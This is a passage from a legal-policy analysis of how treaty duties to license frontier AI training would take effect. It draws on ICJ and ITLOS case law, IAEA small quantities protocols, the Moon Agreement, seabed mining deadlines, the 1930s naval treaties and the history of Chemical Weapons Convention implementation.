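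In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. Such a state must have laws and administrative measures in force for as long as the company has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which manages mining beyond national waters. A private contract between the state and the company is not enough. Under the same approach, a government could not rely on voluntary agreements with its AI companies alone. The chamber tied the timing of the duty to the mining activity, rather than to damage or the date the state joined the treaty, which is close to the just-in-time reading of the licensing sentence.

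The same tribunal advised in 2024 that states must exercise due diligence over greenhouse gas emissions that pollute the sea, which requires a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice added that a state may be responsible for failing to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private companies. This treats the missing law as the state's own wrong, separate from what the companies did. But emissions were already causing harm, so the judges did not have to decide whether a missing law is a breach before any harm has occurred.

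It is uncertain whether any of this binds a state that has joined no AI treaty. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships of mines in its waters, so duties to protect other states extend beyond pollution. But Albania knew about the mines, and a government may know very little about a training run. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) treats prevention as a matter of authorising and regulating activities before harm occurs, but covers only harm through physical consequences. Its articles might apply to a laboratory that uses an AI model to make pathogens, but they fit the release of the model much less well. A treaty that expressly requires due diligence in regulating AI would avoid most of this argument.

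### Authorities that favour waiting

Article 14(3) of the state responsibility articles is the best authority for a reluctant government. Under it, a state breaches a duty to prevent a given event when the event occurs. The International Law Commission explained that such duties usually require only a state's best efforts, not success. A breach therefore requires both the event and an inadequate effort to stop it, so a state that makes no effort is not in breach if the event never occurs.

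The rule became slightly less rigid during drafting. Under the version that the Commission began debating at its *1476th Meeting* (1978), a state breached a duty of prevention only if the event occurred. The final text says when the breach occurs but omits that wording, and under the commentary, whether a breach requires the event depends on the particular duty. This leaves room to argue that some duties of prevention include separate steps that a state can fail to take before any event occurs. The argument is reasonable, but a government shouldn't rely on it to make a treaty effective.

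The International Court of Justice applied Article 14(3) in its 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It found that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed to prevent it. The authorities in Belgrade had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces, must have been aware of a serious risk, and had not shown that they took any step to prevent the killings. The Court held that the duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But Serbia would not have been responsible for its inaction if the genocide had not happened.

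Both sides in the AI debate can use this judgment. A reluctant state can argue that it isn't responsible for failing to pass a law unless the event occurs. Its critics can reply that the duty to act arises earlier, once the state should have noticed a risk, even if the event isn't certain. They can add that the Court expressly declined to set a rule for every treaty that includes a duty to prevent something. The judgment is therefore persuasive where an AI treaty uses similar wording, but much less so where it doesn't.

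The third authority is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute about dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project, so Czechoslovakia built an alternative known as Variant C, which diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water. The International Court of Justice held that the diversion in October 1992 was unlawful. The preceding eleven months of construction were not, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the works, which "did not therefore predetermine the final decision". The Court also held that Hungary acted prematurely when it announced in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty, because Czechoslovakia had not yet breached it.

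A missing law is only loosely comparable to the preparations in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. Czechoslovakia was preparing to do something unlawful and could have stopped at any time before the diversion. A state without a licensing law can avoid a breach only by acting, which takes time. If it needs eighteen months to pass a law and a covered training run is six months away, its failure is largely predetermined. A tribunal could reason that the breach begins at that point, before the run. No court appears to have extended the ruling in this way, and the Commission regarded the line between preparation and breach as a matter of judgement and degree.

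### Why the verb matters

The two groups of authorities conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of duty. *Belgium v. Senegal* concerned a treaty that told states to equip themselves with a law. Article 14(3) applies when a treaty tells them to prevent an event. A drafter can move a clause from one group to the other by changing its verb:

> Each Party shall **require a licence for** the training of any model exceeding the capability threshold in Annex A.

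> Each Party shall **prevent** the unlicensed training of any model exceeding the capability threshold in Annex A.

Under the second version, a state without a law could argue from Article 14(3) that it cannot be in breach until an unlicensed run takes place, even though this version seems stricter and a negotiator who wanted a strong treaty might prefer it. The first version requires the state to have a rule, and the absence of a rule is visible before any run. When the rule must exist still depends on the choice between the day-one and just-in-time readings, but Article 14(3) doesn't obviously apply. Drafters who want both effects can use both verbs in separate sentences.

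### Three states without a law

Three hypothetical states belong to a treaty that contains the original licensing sentence and a separate duty to exercise due diligence in regulating dangerous models. None has a licensing law. The first is home to companies that build frontier models and train them there. The second has no frontier developer, but it has large data centres that foreign developers rent. The third has no frontier developers or large data centres.

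The country with the developers is in the weakest legal position. Under the day-one reading, it is in breach as soon as the treaty binds it. Under the just-in-time reading, it can still wait, but its due diligence duty makes waiting risky. Its officials can ask the companies about their plans, read their published test results and watch how quickly capabilities are improving. Like Serbia in 1995, it cannot easily claim ignorance of a risk that outsiders can see, and it has more power than any other state to influence the people creating that risk. In the Srebrenica judgment, the court treated that power as central to due diligence. If a company announced a covered run for the following year and the government did nothing, a claim of breach would be fairly strong even before the run started, though Article 14(3) would remain the government's best defence.

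The country with data centres has a more plausible excuse, because its planners know how much electricity each site uses but may not know whether a customer is training a model or running a video service. A reasonable government would notice this and require operators to report unusually large training runs. Once the sites are big enough for a covered run, due diligence would probably require at least that, along with a power to stop such a run. The licensing sentence also covers the run itself, wherever the developer has its headquarters, though a treaty should state this expressly.

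A poorer country with data centres might ask for a lower standard, but the law of the sea opinions only partly support this. In 2024 the tribunal accepted that states with greater capabilities and resources must do more. But in 2011 the seabed chamber refused to give developing states a generally lighter duty when they sponsor mining, because companies would then register in countries with weak rules. AI developers could similarly rent computing power in such countries. A tribunal would probably expect every country that hosts such data centres to have the basic law, while accepting that some would rely on foreign experts to evaluate the models.

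A country with neither developers nor data centres has the best case for waiting to legislate. It has little to foresee and almost nobody to regulate, and the construction of a large data centre would give it long notice. Under the just-in-time reading, it has probably done nothing wrong. But *Belgium v. Senegal* suggests that waiting is still risky. The alleged crimes took place in Chad, and Senegal needed its law because the suspect had come to live in Senegal. The Court also observed that the convention's preventive effect grows with the number of parties. If an AI treaty aims to leave no country where an unlicensed developer can work, having no developers today is a weak reason for having no law.

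How much notice a country gets also depends on the threshold. A company cannot quickly move a training run of 10^26 FLOP to a country without data centres. If the annex describes a capability, however, a small team might take an openly released model and train it further on modest hardware until it crosses the threshold. Foreseeability then depends on which models are available to download, and the country with neither may have only weeks of notice. Its position in 2029 is still much better than that of the country with developers, but it would be unwise to treat having no AI industry as a permanent defence.

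### What another state could claim before a crossing

If the treaty expressly required members to prepare their national law by a deadline, another member could claim a breach the day after it passed. If the treaty contained only the licensing sentence, that member would have to persuade a tribunal to accept the day-one reading or to find that due diligence already required a law. The complaining member might not need to show that the missing law had harmed it. When Belgium brought a case against Senegal over Habré, Senegal objected that none of his alleged victims was Belgian at the time of the offences. The International Court of Justice replied that every party to the Convention against Torture has a common interest in the others' compliance. An AI treaty could secure the same result by stating that each member owes its duties to all the others.

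A state's statements and legislation can also make a claim of breach easier to establish. Some national systems let one party to a contract sue when the other refuses in advance to perform, but international law appears to have no general equivalent. However, the International Law Commission pointed out that a state could repudiate a treaty before performance is due, and Article 60 of the Vienna Convention treats an unjustified repudiation as a material breach. A minister who announces that the country will never require licences may well have repudiated the treaty, but saying that the licensing bill is delayed is not repudiation. A long statutory exemption for the largest developer, like the one imagined earlier for a signatory, would be easier to challenge than a missing law, because a state can break some duties just by passing an incompatible law.

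Litigation would be slow, however. Belgium first asked for Habré's extradition in September 2005 and obtained its judgment in July 2012. The convention required it to attempt negotiation, request arbitration and then wait six months before going to court. If an AI treaty required similar steps, AI systems could easily reach its threshold before the states had completed them. A state could also avoid a claim over its missing law by passing the law before the other state sued, as Senegal did, though in an AI dispute that would give the complaining state most of what it wanted. Hungary's experience suggests that a state should be slow to end the treaty while the dispute continues.

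### What it could claim afterwards

The claim is much simpler once a covered run has started without a licence, because the licensing duty then applies under both the day-one and just-in-time readings, and the missing law is no defence. The other members could ask for a declaration of breach and an order that the state pass and apply its law without further delay. The Court unanimously ordered Senegal to submit Habré's case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite him.

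Compensation would be far harder to obtain. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that efforts to prevent the genocide would have failed anyway. But it awarded Bosnia and Herzegovina only a declaration, not compensation, because it could not be sufficiently certain that those efforts would have succeeded. A country harmed by an unlicensed model would likewise have to show that the missing law would have led an official to refuse the licence, or to impose conditions that prevented the damage, and that the company would have obeyed.

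Some breaches would also leave little for a court to stop. The International Law Commission gave the example of a duty to prevent the publication of certain information, which may become pointless once someone publishes it. A duty to prevent the release of a dangerous model's weights is similar. A court could order the state to license the next model, but it could not recall copies that people around the world had already downloaded.

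## Learning from treaties whose duties waited for a future event

Governments have written several treaty duties that apply only once a technology arrives. Some have been in force for decades, but judges have seldom ruled on such duties. The closest match to a capability-threshold trigger is in nuclear inspections, where most of a state's duties are suspended until it holds more than a set amount of nuclear material. Treaties on the Moon, the deep seabed and battleships used other triggers, and each went wrong in a way that drafters of an AI treaty can learn from.

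### Nuclear safeguards for states with little material

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. They keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it goes into weapons. For a country that owns a little depleted uranium in hospital shielding, the full procedure would be mostly paperwork. The IAEA therefore offers such countries a small quantities protocol, a short addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the detailed procedures.

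Saudi Arabia accepted the original wording, which appears at the end of the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2009). "Until such time as" the country has nuclear material above certain limits, or has any in a nuclear facility, most of Part II of the agreement is "in abeyance". The limits are:

- one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, on a weighted count
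- ten tonnes of natural uranium and slightly depleted uranium
- twenty tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium
- twenty tonnes of thorium

The weighting reflects how useful the material would be in a bomb. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight multiplied by the enrichment, and uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent counts at its weight multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment. A state therefore reaches the limit with about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 125 kilograms enriched to 4 per cent, a typical level for power-station fuel. A facility means a reactor, an enrichment plant or a similar installation, or any other place that customarily uses more than a small amount of material.

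This is a very clear trigger. The suspension ends when a state crosses it, and nobody has to declare that this has happened. The state must warn the IAEA "sufficiently in advance" of exceeding a limit, or six months before it brings material into a facility, whichever comes first.

The agreement also contains a preparatory duty. Part I applies from the first day, and its Article 7 obliges the state to "establish and maintain" a national system for accounting for its nuclear material. But the article that lists what the system must include, such as measurements, stocktaking and procedures for reporting to the IAEA, is in Part II, so the protocol suspends it. A government could have claimed that one official keeping paper records was a national system, and the IAEA would have had trouble proving that it wasn't.

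The larger flaw was that the original protocol suspended both the initial report, in which a state lists all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's right to inspect. Without these, the IAEA could not tell whether a state was still below the limits. A state had to supply evidence that it had crossed the limits only after it had crossed them, so the trigger depended almost entirely on the state's honesty.

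Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's Board of Governors in 2005 that the protocol was a remaining weakness in the system. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005) summarised his report. The IAEA had no credible information that any state with a protocol was working on nuclear weapons, but it had very limited means of checking. Only 20 of the 75 states with protocols in force also had an Additional Protocol in force, which gives inspectors wider access, and even an Additional Protocol did not entitle the IAEA to an initial report. The six months' notice was also a problem because a state could finish building a reactor before it had to tell the IAEA.

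ElBaradei would have preferred to abolish the protocols. The Board instead revised them, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* (2005) reported, and on 20 September 2005 it decided to approve only the new wording from then on. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements in connection with the Treaty on* (2006) contains three important changes. Every state with a protocol must now submit the initial report. Inspectors may visit to verify it. The suspension ends as soon as a state decides to build or authorise a facility, which can be years before any fuel arrives. The state must tell the IAEA of that decision and supply early design information.

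The revision kept many of the original exemptions. States below the limits still don't have to accept routine inspections or send regular accounting reports. The detailed requirements for a national accounting system also remain suspended, which seems a mistake, since a state that has just decided to build a reactor will need that system soon.

The revision bound states that already had protocols only if they agreed to it in an exchange of letters. The safeguards agreement lets the Board raise the exempt quantities for every state on its own authority, but tightening a protocol required that state's consent. The IAEA (2005) reported 76 protocols in force at the time. By 30 June 2025, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 86 states with the revised text and 13 with the original. The number with the original text had fallen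 to 11 by the end of that year, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

The IAEA's main response has been to stop drawing its yearly conclusion, for states with the original protocol, on whether their nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. It left out 15 of these states in its findings for 2024. In June 2026, the European Union was still urging the remaining states to update or give up their protocols, in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The damage has probably been small, because most of these states have no nuclear industry. But although the Board considered the options in June 2005 and adopted a correction that September, some states have still not accepted it more than twenty years later.

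### How Saudi Arabia left the protocol

Saudi Arabia signed the original protocol on 16 June 2005, during the meeting in which the Board discussed its flaws. The Board approved the text the same day. Its September decision to stop accepting that text from other states did not undo the approval, so the text entered into force for Saudi Arabia in January 2009, more than three years later.

The weakness began to matter in practice when Saudi Arabia started building a small research reactor in Riyadh in 2018. Under the original text, Saudi Arabia could finish building it and keep most safeguards suspended, as long as it brought in no fuel and stayed below the quantity limits. The revised text would have ended the suspension once Saudi Arabia decided to build the reactor.

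Saudi Arabia eventually gave up the protocol voluntarily. In September 2023 its energy minister told the IAEA's General Conference that the kingdom had decided to do so and was working to "establish the necessary mechanisms", according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia reiterates plans for nuclear energy*. The kingdom made the formal request in July 2024, and in September the minister said the essential administrative preparations were complete, Nuclear Engineering International (2024) reported. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2024).

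Those fifteen months are a rough guide to lead time, but the conditions were favourable. Saudi Arabia is rich, wanted a nuclear industry and chose its own date, and some of the work must have begun before the announcement. *Small Quantities Protocol to Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement* (Ahmad, 2024) lists what the change required: regulatory infrastructure, a working accounting system, a first inventory, arrangements for inspections, trained staff, and controls on nuclear imports and exports. Saudi Arabia had been under a general duty to have an accounting system since 2009, yet it was still setting up mechanisms fourteen years later. This suggests that a duty to prepare achieves little if the treaty suspends both the details of that duty and the inspections that would test compliance.

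When Saudi Arabia left the protocol, the IAEA gained its ordinary powers but not the wider ones in the Additional Protocol. A planned nuclear agreement with the United States doesn't require Saudi Arabia to sign the Additional Protocol, but the IAEA's chief said in September 2026 that something close to it on some points was in preparation (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*).

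The lesson for an AI treaty is to exempt reporting and inspection from any suspension. A state below the capability threshold could be excused from the licensing system, but it should still declare its large data centres and training runs and allow inspectors to check the declaration. The 2005 revision also suggests setting the trigger earlier, at the decision to authorise a large training run or build the data centre for it, because that decision is easier to act on than the existence of the finished model.

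### The Moon Agreement's promise of a mining regime

The nuclear trigger failed because nobody could check it. Article 11(5) of the 1979 Moon Agreement has a vaguer trigger that has never been tested. The parties undertake to establish an international regime for exploiting the Moon's natural resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".

The Moon Agreement's phrase "about to become feasible" could refer to the first successful extraction of water from lunar soil, the first company with a credible plan to do it, or the point at which mining might make a profit. These could be decades apart. The drafters were right to want the regime in place before mining began, but "about to" makes the trigger depend on a forecast that the agreement does not require anyone to make.

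Under Article 18 of the Moon Agreement, one third of the parties can request a review conference, which meets if a majority agrees and must then consider whether to carry out Article 11(5), taking account of technological developments. Article 18 also put the question of a review on the UN General Assembly's agenda for 1994, ten years after the agreement entered into force. The Assembly considered the question and took no further action. The parties' only duty to prepare is to tell the UN and the public, as far as practicable, about any resources they discover. They don't have to pass mining laws or name an office to license companies.

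Nobody has had to decide when mining is about to become feasible, partly because nobody has mined the Moon. The agreement's membership matters at least as much, because its 17 parties include none of the five countries that have landed a spacecraft softly on the Moon. The parties could hold a conference now and agree on a regime that bound no likely miner. The United States denied from the start that the agreement imposed a moratorium, so in its view companies don't have to wait for a regime before they mine.

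Meanwhile, the United States in 2015, Luxembourg in 2017 and Japan in 2021 passed laws that let companies own the resources they extract in space. Saudi Arabia withdrew from the Moon Agreement in January 2024, after joining the American-led Artemis Accords, which accept that companies may extract such resources. The longer the parties to the Agreement wait to apply Article 11(5), the more existing rights their regime would have to displace.

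An AI treaty whose duties began when dangerous systems were "about to become feasible" would risk the same inaction. Early warning is a sensible aim, but the treaty needs a body that must consider the forecast on a fixed schedule, say every six months, and publish its answer even if that answer is "not yet".

### The two-year deadline for seabed mining rules

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs approval from the International Seabed Authority before it can mine the international seabed. When states revised this arrangement in the 1994 Implementation Agreement, the Authority had no rules for commercial mining because mining seemed far off. The states agreed that if one of their companies intended to apply for approval, its state could request the rules, and the Authority's Council, a body of 36 member states, would have to complete them within two years.

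Under the agreement, if the Council is late and an application is pending, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application, using the convention's general principles and any provisional rules.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, made the request in June 2021. It was sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, which wanted to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific seabed. Nauru had passed a national law on sponsoring such companies in 2015, so it was better prepared than the Authority. The deadline expired on 9 July 2023 without agreed rules. The Council had discussed drafts for years, but delegations still disagreed about environmental standards, inspections and payments.

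They also disagreed about what the missed deadline meant. On one reading, "shall" obliges the Council to approve a pending application, at least provisionally. On the other, the Council must first "consider" the application, which would be pointless if it could not refuse a plan that failed to protect the marine environment. The disagreement matters more because the voting rules make a plan hard to reject. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its interest groups. If the Council doesn't decide within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved by default.

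The Council left the argument unresolved. In 2023 it said that commercial mining should not begin without rules, and agreed to decide how to handle any application that arrived before the rules were adopted. It set itself a target of adopting them in 2025, but missed that target too.

In April 2025 The Metals Company applied instead to the United States, which has never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. President Trump had signed an order that month to speed up permits. In January 2026 the American regulator combined exploration and mining applications into one procedure, and the company filed a new application under it. At the start of 2026 the Authority still had no mining rules, and nobody had yet sent the Authority a mining application that would force it to interpret the 1994 clause on provisional approval. On the usual reading, the missed deadline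 still matters, because that clause would cover any application that arrived before the rules.

The seabed trigger is the clearest of these examples after the nuclear one. A letter starts a period that ends on a known date. The deadline made negotiators work harder, but they still did not agree. A drafter should therefore give most attention to what happens if the deadline passes before the rules are ready. In that case the seabed clause favours the applicant, or at least can be read that way. If an AI treaty aims to prevent unlicensed training, it should bar everyone from training a covered model until the rules exist. Developers would object that slow officials could then block them indefinitely, and the treaty could address this with provisional safety conditions agreed in advance.

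### Naval limits that gave way when others built more

In the naval treaties of the 1930s, by contrast, triggers released states from limits that already applied. The 1930 London Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits. Article 21 allowed a party to exceed its limits, after notifying the others, if it believed that new construction by a country not bound by them materially affected its security. The others could then make proportionate increases. Each government judged the threat for itself. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

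Japan walked out of the next round of talks, so the 1936 treaty at first bound only Britain, the United States and France. It limited the size of individual ships, with a limit of 35,000 tons for battleships. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits, Article 25 allowed a party to depart from them as far as it considered necessary for its security. The party first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, consult them to keep the departure small, and wait three months.

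By early 1938 the three governments suspected that Japan was building oversized battleships. In February they asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan refused. On 31 March they gave notice under the clause, and on 30 June they signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons. Their suspicion was correct, but they had badly underestimated the ships' size. Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of roughly 64,000 tons, in November 1937.

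The parties had to exchange details of their building programmes every year, but Japan had no such duty because it was not a party. The trigger formally required a ship that broke the limits, but the governments acted on rumours and Japan's refusal to answer. That was reasonable, since proof might not have come until the ship was nearly finished, but the treaty did not say whether a refusal to answer was enough. An AI treaty with a similar clause should state what follows when a government refuses to answer a question about a suspected training run.

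A lesser-known provision of the 1936 treaty is more useful on preparation. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Britain wanted its new battleships by 1940 and could not wait, so it ordered 14-inch guns in 1936. For their next battleships, American designers planned mountings that could take either size. When Japan refused the limit, the United States switched to 16-inch guns, but Britain had to complete its ships with 14-inch ones. The United States could change course because it had prepared for both outcomes, while knowing the decision date did not help Britain, whose lead time was too long for it to wait.

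The clause also preserved a common limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none listed criteria for ending the whole treaty once its aim had been met. Most instead covered what happens when a state wants to leave early. The naval clause gave such a state a less drastic option than withdrawal, and the three parties adopted a higher shared limit without abandoning the treaty. War ended the arrangement the following year.

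| Treaty | Clarity of trigger | Who decides | Preparation required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quantities protocol, original text | High: listed quantities, or material in a facility | The state, by its own notice | A national accounting system, with its details suspended | The IAEA could not verify that states were below the limits |
| Small quantities protocol, revised text | High: listed quantities, or a decision to build a facility | The state, but inspectors can check its report | The same, plus an initial report and early design information | Most states accepted it, but 11 still had the old text at the end of 2025 |
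| Moon Agreement, Article 11(5) | Low: mining "about to become feasible" | Nobody in particular; a review conference may consider it | Sharing information about discovered resources | No regime and no decision |
| Seabed two-year rule | High for the deadline, low for the default | A requesting state starts the clock; the Council writes the rules | None for the request itself, though sponsors of miners need national laws | Missed deadline in 2023; no mining rules at the start of 2026 |
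| London naval treaties | Medium: construction by an outside power, and the party's own view of its security | Each party, after notice and, from 1936, consultation | Exchange of building plans among parties | A higher battleship limit in 1938, based on suspicion |

### Where the comparison with AI fails

All these treaties were written on the assumption that construction would be slow. A reactor or a battleship takes years to build, and lunar mining was still a distant prospect after four decades. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre so far took about four months. The six months' notice in the original nuclear protocol would be longer than that, and Saudi Arabia's fifteen months of preparation would be nearly four times as long. A trigger based on the decision to build gives a nuclear regulator years to prepare, but might give an AI regulator only a few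 months. If the developer already has the computers, the regulator might have only the time between a training run's approval and its start. The basic reporting law therefore has to exist before any such decision, even if the rest of the licensing system can wait.

A second difference is that private companies decide whether to train the AI models that would cross a threshold, and their governments may learn of those plans from the press. Governments order battleships and nearly always build, own or license reactors, so a state that promises advance notice of these is usually describing its own plans. An AI treaty that copied the nuclear notice clause would oblige a state to report company plans it has no legal right to know about, unless national law already required companies to disclose them.

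Companies can also adapt their behavior to a treaty's wording. Finke argues that private firms would work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing limits on AI, whatever the condition was meant to achieve. If crossing a threshold triggered restrictions instead, the same firms would have reason to stay just below it, for example by splitting a training run or testing a model in a way that understates its abilities. A threshold measured in kilograms of plutonium would be harder to evade in these ways. The seabed case is a milder example. A mining company first worked through a small state that could trigger the treaty's deadline, then applied to a large state outside the treaty.

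Finally, each country's nuclear holdings affect only its own suspension. Saudi Arabia could anticipate its reactor and choose when to leave the protocol. In the sample AI clause, one determination by the Council would start the licensing duty for every party at once. Countries with no developers would have no warning from their own industry and no control over the date.

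## Learning from treaties that required national laws and authorities early

A treaty of this kind may require a country to pass an AI licensing law before it has any AI developers. States have accepted comparable duties in treaties on chemical weapons, patents, disease and the ozone layer, each of which required members to create laws, offices or working systems before they needed them. Many states met these duties late, some by decades.

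### The missing date in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons. Many of their ingredients also have civilian uses, so members must declare certain chemical plants and open them to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A government can hardly meet these obligations without legal power over private companies.

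Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member state to "adopt the necessary measures to implement its obligations". Each state must ban people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, back the ban with criminal penalties, and apply those penalties to its own nationals abroad. It must also name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed.

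A state must report which office it has chosen as its national authority when the convention enters into force for it, but the convention sets no deadline for passing the national laws. According to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the OPCW merely expected states to pass them soon after ratifying. But members' first declarations were due within 30 days, and a state might need a statute to collect the information for them.

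Members tried to fix this in October 2003. Under the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), states without the necessary laws were to set target dates and finish by November 2005, and the OPCW's staff would help those that asked. The OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) recorded that 51 of 154 members had laws covering the convention's key requirements at the start. Over the next two years, the staff helped 107 states and worked on 152 draft laws. Despite this help, the number of members with full legislation rose by only eight, to 59. Twenty states joined in the same period, which held the percentage down.

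The causes were mostly ordinary. Officials had to persuade other ministries that the convention concerned them, and experienced drafters were scarce. Some bills had to be rewritten after elections or changes of government. Finished bills then had to compete for parliamentary time. In a further count in 2007, the OPCW found that 105 states still lacked comprehensive measures.

Progress has been better since then. The latest figures are in the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025):

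| Date | Member states | With full legislation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 154 | 51 | 33% |
| November 2004 | 166 | 52 | 31% |
| October 2005 | 174 | 59 | 34% |
| 2013 (new criteria) | 189 | 107 | 57% |
| July 2025 (new criteria) | 193 | 130 | 67% |

Members agreed on new criteria in 2013, so the later rows are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. "Full legislation" now means the minimum a country needs if it has no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. This minimum includes definitions, penalties and controls on trade in listed chemicals. After 28 years, 63 states lack it. Of these, 36 have part of it and 27 have reported no law. Twenty-five of the 27 have told the OPCW they have a draft, though some drafts have not advanced for years.

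Members have done much better at naming a national authority, and only Somalia has yet to do so. The date in Article VII may have helped, but naming an authority also takes only a single letter, and the authority may then do very little. GAO reported in 2004 that a large number of national authorities were ineffective because they lacked money and staff. Nearly a third of members had been late with their annual declarations in 2003. Members now seem more punctual, at least for the most dangerous chemicals. OPCW (2026) recorded three states that missed the deadline for declaring their 2026 plans for facilities that handle these chemicals.

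### How the United States missed its own deadline

The United States did much to bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention, then breached it within weeks. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention entered into force, and the first declarations were due in May. The United States submitted a declaration that month but left out commercial facilities. *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* (Leklem, 1998) explains that Congress had not passed the implementing legislation, so the government could not require private companies to comply with the treaty.

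The Senate passed a chemical weapons bill in May 1997. The House of Representatives attached it that November to sanctions on Russian firms accused of helping Iran's missile programme. President Clinton opposed the sanctions and threatened a veto, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Even in US, Treaty to Halt Chemical Arms Is Unfulfilled*. He vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. The dispute over sanctions, which was unrelated to chemical plants, delayed the chemical weapons provisions until that October, when Congress passed them as part of a large spending law.

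According to the Federal Register (1999), the new Act allowed the government to require companies to submit declarations and give access to their sites. But no rules yet specified what companies had to declare. According to *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control* (Levy, 1999), the president assigned the work to government departments by executive order in June 1999, the departments published draft rules in July, and the final rules came out on 30 December. The government submitted its first industry declarations in March 2000 and completed the first industry inspection that May, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the system.

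The industry declarations were about 34 months late. Roughly half of that delay came before the Act passed in October 1998 and half came after. A treaty body that stopped checking once the Act passed would have recorded a success while the OPCW still had no information about American companies.

The American breach also burdened other countries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reported that the OPCW moved some of the industry inspections it had planned in the United States for 1999 to other countries, which caused resentment. European governments had already complained that close to 60 per cent of the 1998 industry inspections took place in their countries. The United States also suspected Iran, which had submitted no declaration by April 1998, of hiding a weapons programme, but Leklem found that the breach had severely limited Washington's use of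 the convention's inspection rules.

Congress also used the Act to take back some of what the United States had agreed to. A member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another of cheating, but the Act lets the president refuse one that might threaten national security. The Act also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Levy pointed out that the convention requires members to accept challenge inspections and lets inspectors have samples analysed off-site. A parliament that legislates after ratification can change what its country agreed to, and by then the other parties have little leverage.

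An AI treaty with a reporting duty could easily repeat the American experience. A government might ratify in good faith but have nothing to send the treaty body when its first report fell due, because its bill had been tied to an unrelated dispute about chip exports. The United Kingdom avoided this problem by passing its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, the year before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The Act places duties directly on companies and universities, and ministers must report to Parliament on it each year. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers declarations, inspections and licensing. A small national authority handles all three.

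### Why India's instructions to its patent offices were not enough

India, by contrast, had working patent offices but no sound law behind them. The resulting case, usually called *India – Patents*, led to the strongest ruling on whether a state must create legal mechanisms before anyone needs them.

When the World Trade Organization (WTO) began on 1 January 1995, its agreement on intellectual property required members to offer patents on medicines and farm chemicals. India did not grant these patents and, as a developing country, had until 2005 to start. From the outset, however, Article 70.8 required it to provide "a means" of filing patent applications, so that inventions would still count as new when officials examined them years later. Lawyers call this filing system the mailbox. Article 70.9 also required India to grant exclusive marketing rights for up to five years to mailbox applicants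 who had obtained a patent and marketing approval in another member country and marketing approval in India.

The Indian government first created both systems through an ordinance, a temporary decree. According to a commentary on Law Insider, the ordinance lapsed in 1995 before Parliament had agreed on a permanent law. The government told the patent offices to carry on without one, and by 15 October 1997 they had received 1,924 applications, 531 of them from American applicants, and had rejected none.

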